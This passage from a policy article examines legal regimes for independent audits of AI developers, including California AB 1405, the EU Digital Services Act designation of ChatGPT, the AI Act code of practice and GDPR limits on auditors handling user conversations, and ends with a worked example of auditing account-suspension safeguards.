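From January 1, 2029, the second law, AB 1405, will require auditors to register before they sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not audit her own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Her firm also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the company within the past 12 months.

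The most useful provision for audits of user records requires the auditor to describe any material gaps in the information, systems or access available to her. If a company barred her from reading flagged conversations, she would have to disclose that in her report. Such a disclosure would resolve the ambiguity about METR's access to Anthropic's customer data for anyone who reads the report. But the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, and doesn't require the company to publish it.

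AB 1405 also requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. An auditor who based a finding on 300 private conversations might think she had to keep all 300. It would be safer for her to keep only the case numbers, her reasoning and a cryptographic fingerprint of each conversation, while the company kept the originals. The state has yet to decide whether these records would satisfy the law, and they would be useless if the company deleted the originals.

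The enacted text of California AB 1405 does not ban unauthorised disclosure by auditors, although AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a summary of a draft from March 2026, lists such a ban. The agency can still adopt further standards of professional conduct, and companies will no doubt put confidentiality clauses in their contracts.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", referring to the rules she expected to come after California's. Compulsory audits begin in Illinois in 2028, and registration begins in California in 2029.

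### The Digital Services Act now covers ChatGPT

The EU has had compulsory audits for several years. Under Article 37 of the DSA, a designated service must pay for a yearly audit of its compliance with the act, give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer the auditor's questions. It may not try to influence the auditor unduly. Article 37 sets requirements for auditors' independence and expertise but creates no licensing system, although Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* describes the auditors as accredited.

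ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. The European Commission announced on August 31, 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so the first audit will probably finish around the start of 2028. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

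The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT answers questions partly by searching the web. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. This leaves some doubt about which conversations an auditor may examine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, but Search Engine Journal reads the decision as designating ChatGPT itself.

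The difference could matter a great deal for someone who tells ChatGPT about self-harm without triggering a web search. The DSA requires designated services to assess and reduce risks to minors and to users' mental health, which the Illinois audit largely leaves out. An auditor who could examine only search conversations might miss many of the most worrying ones. The Commission can investigate the systems behind ChatGPT, so it may eventually settle the question.

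Article 40 gives researchers a separate way to get the records. They apply to the national regulator, which for ChatGPT is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. They must be independent of commercial interests, explain why they need the data and show that they can protect it. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data unless it doesn't have it or access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, in which case the company has 15 days to propose an alternative.

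The Commission's detailed 2025 rules give examples of data researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and how they responded. The researchers can work in a secure environment instead of taking copies away. They must study risks to society or the measures against them, which is a different task from certifying compliance. A regulator decides whether their question justifies the intrusion, whereas in the PySyft pilots, LinkedIn and Dailymotion could refuse a question.

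### What published DSA audits have shown

The first group of platforms designated by the Commission published their audit reports in late 2024. Several auditors gave negative overall opinions. A negative opinion may not mean a serious failure, because under the Commission's audit rules a single failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative. Readers have to check the conclusion on each obligation to learn whether a service filled in a form incorrectly or failed to protect children.

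In some reports, the auditor gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. Article 37 lets an auditor leave an obligation out if she explains why she could not reach an opinion on it. Caution is understandable while a regulator is preparing a case, but it gives readers the least information where the regulator has the strongest doubts.

The reports generally describe interviews, inspections of internal documents and systems, and samples of individual decisions, such as how a platform handled a complaint about a post. They give much less detail about whether the auditors saw users' names and how they protected them. The reports are therefore some evidence that outsiders can inspect case records under professional secrecy, but they offer little guidance on how much personal data such an inspection needs.

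### The AI Act, the White House accord and Congress

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require a yearly outside audit. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it, including its source code. Those experts work for the office, so the developer can't choose or dismiss them.

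A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for suitable evaluators and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Under the code, evaluators mainly get access to models, including versions with fewer safeguards. The code lists privacy-preserving logging as one way developers can monitor a model after release, but doesn't entitle evaluators to read those logs.

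In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that skipped the audit would not be breaking the law. "External auditor" could also mean anything from a team that spends two weeks reviewing policies to one with access to case files.

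None of the proposals in Congress had become law when Goyal and colleagues described them in late November 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which would embed outside evaluators in AI companies, will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though its supporters could reintroduce it.

A future federal law could replace much of the Illinois system. The Illinois General Assembly allowed developers to comply with a designated federal law instead of the state act, but only if the federal requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

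### When an auditor receives personal data

Since the state laws give little guidance, an auditor who reads users' records has to consult data protection law. The GDPR generally covers a developer's handling of records about its users in the EU, including showing those records to an American auditor.

The developer first needs a legal basis for sharing the data. If Article 37 of the DSA requires the audit, the developer can rely on that legal obligation. It can't do this for an audit that only Illinois requires, because the obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state. For such an audit, or a voluntary one, the most likely basis is "legitimate interests". The developer would have to show that the data is necessary for the audit and that the users' interests don't outweigh the developer's.

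The developer could instead ask users for consent, but people who had used the model to plan a crime would probably refuse, so the auditor's sample would lack the cases she most needed to see.

The GDPR has stricter rules for data about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. Legitimate interests alone do not justify processing such data, which conversations with chatbots often contain. The vet who asked for help with her insurance letter also mentioned her antidepressants. A developer could remove such details before the audit, but an auditor checking safeguards against suicide needs to read about users' mental health. EU legislators could solve this by authorising audits in the public interest, with specific safeguards for sensitive records.

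The minimisation rule limits the data to what the audit needs, so an auditor who checks only review times should not receive conversations. But if the text of conversations is the only evidence of whether a decision was right, the auditor needs a sample of it, and the developer can't cite minimisation to withhold all of it.

If a developer replaces users' names with codes, the data may no longer count as personal data for the auditor. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a banking authority had sent the consulting firm Deloitte comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes instead of names. The court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying the people. But the authority could still identify the shareholders and creditors, so it should have told them that Deloitte might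 receive their comments.

An AI developer would similarly have to tell its users that auditors may receive their records. It should also be cautious about treating coded conversations as anonymous, since someone could have identified the vet without her name.

The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf and under its instructions. Developers may prefer to treat auditors as processors because this gives them more control. But an auditor who takes instructions from the developer about which records to examine isn't very independent. In their guidelines on the two roles, the EU's data protection authorities give the example of an accounting firm that decides for itself what data it needs for an audit, and classify it as a controller.

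A controller needs its own legal basis for processing personal data, must inform the people concerned where practicable, and must normally report a risky data breach to the authorities within 72 hours. Running a program on the company's servers and receiving only a count greatly reduces the risk to users, but an auditor who designs the query may still be a joint controller with these duties. The Court of Justice has held that an organisation can share responsibility for processing data it never sees.

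For business customers, the developer is often itself the processor, and the customer decides how the developer may use the conversations. The developer would then need the customer's permission to show them to an independent auditor. The GDPR also gives the customer a right to audit how the developer handles its data, or to send an auditor to do so. A group of customers could use this right to hire one auditor to check whether the developer has deleted their data or used it in training.

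### Certifying an Illinois duty without names

Under Section 10 of the Illinois act, a developer's framework must describe how it applies safeguards against catastrophic risks, and the developer must follow it. Suppose a framework promises that when an account is flagged for seeking help with biological weapons, staff will review it within 24 hours and suspend it if the flag is correct. Over a year, a classifier flags 4,000 accounts. An auditor could check the promise as follows.

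1. **Completeness.** She compares the 4,000 cases with the number of alerts in the classifier's own records, and plants some test conversations to see whether they appear in the case log.
2. **Timing.** The developer replaces names with numbers, and she compares the time of each flag with the time of its review. Software can do this for all 4,000 cases.
3. **Decisions.** She reads 300 randomly chosen cases on the developer's premises, with the names removed. If every decision was right, she can say with 95% confidence that staff decided no more than 38 of the 4,000 cases wrongly.
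4. **Suspensions.** For each account that staff decided to suspend, she checks that it shows no activity after that date.

None of these steps requires users' names, but the third requires private conversations, and some of those may reveal who wrote them. For customers with zero data retention, the developer may have no conversations to show the auditor, who would then have to describe that part of the promise as untested.

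She would also have to decide what "substantially complied" means, because the act doesn't define it. Twelve late reviews out of 4,000 might be immaterial if all twelve users were students with homework questions, but even one could be material if the user was trying to make a pathogen more infectious.

The auditor's certificate would cover only what the developer had promised in its framework. If it had promised to keep dangerous people out, she would also need evidence that it had checked new accounts against the suspended ones. But the developer writes its own framework, much as Facebook's management wrote the criteria for PwC's assessments, so it can choose to promise only that it will suspend accounts. The auditor could then truthfully certify that it had complied, even if a suspended user had opened a new account the next day.
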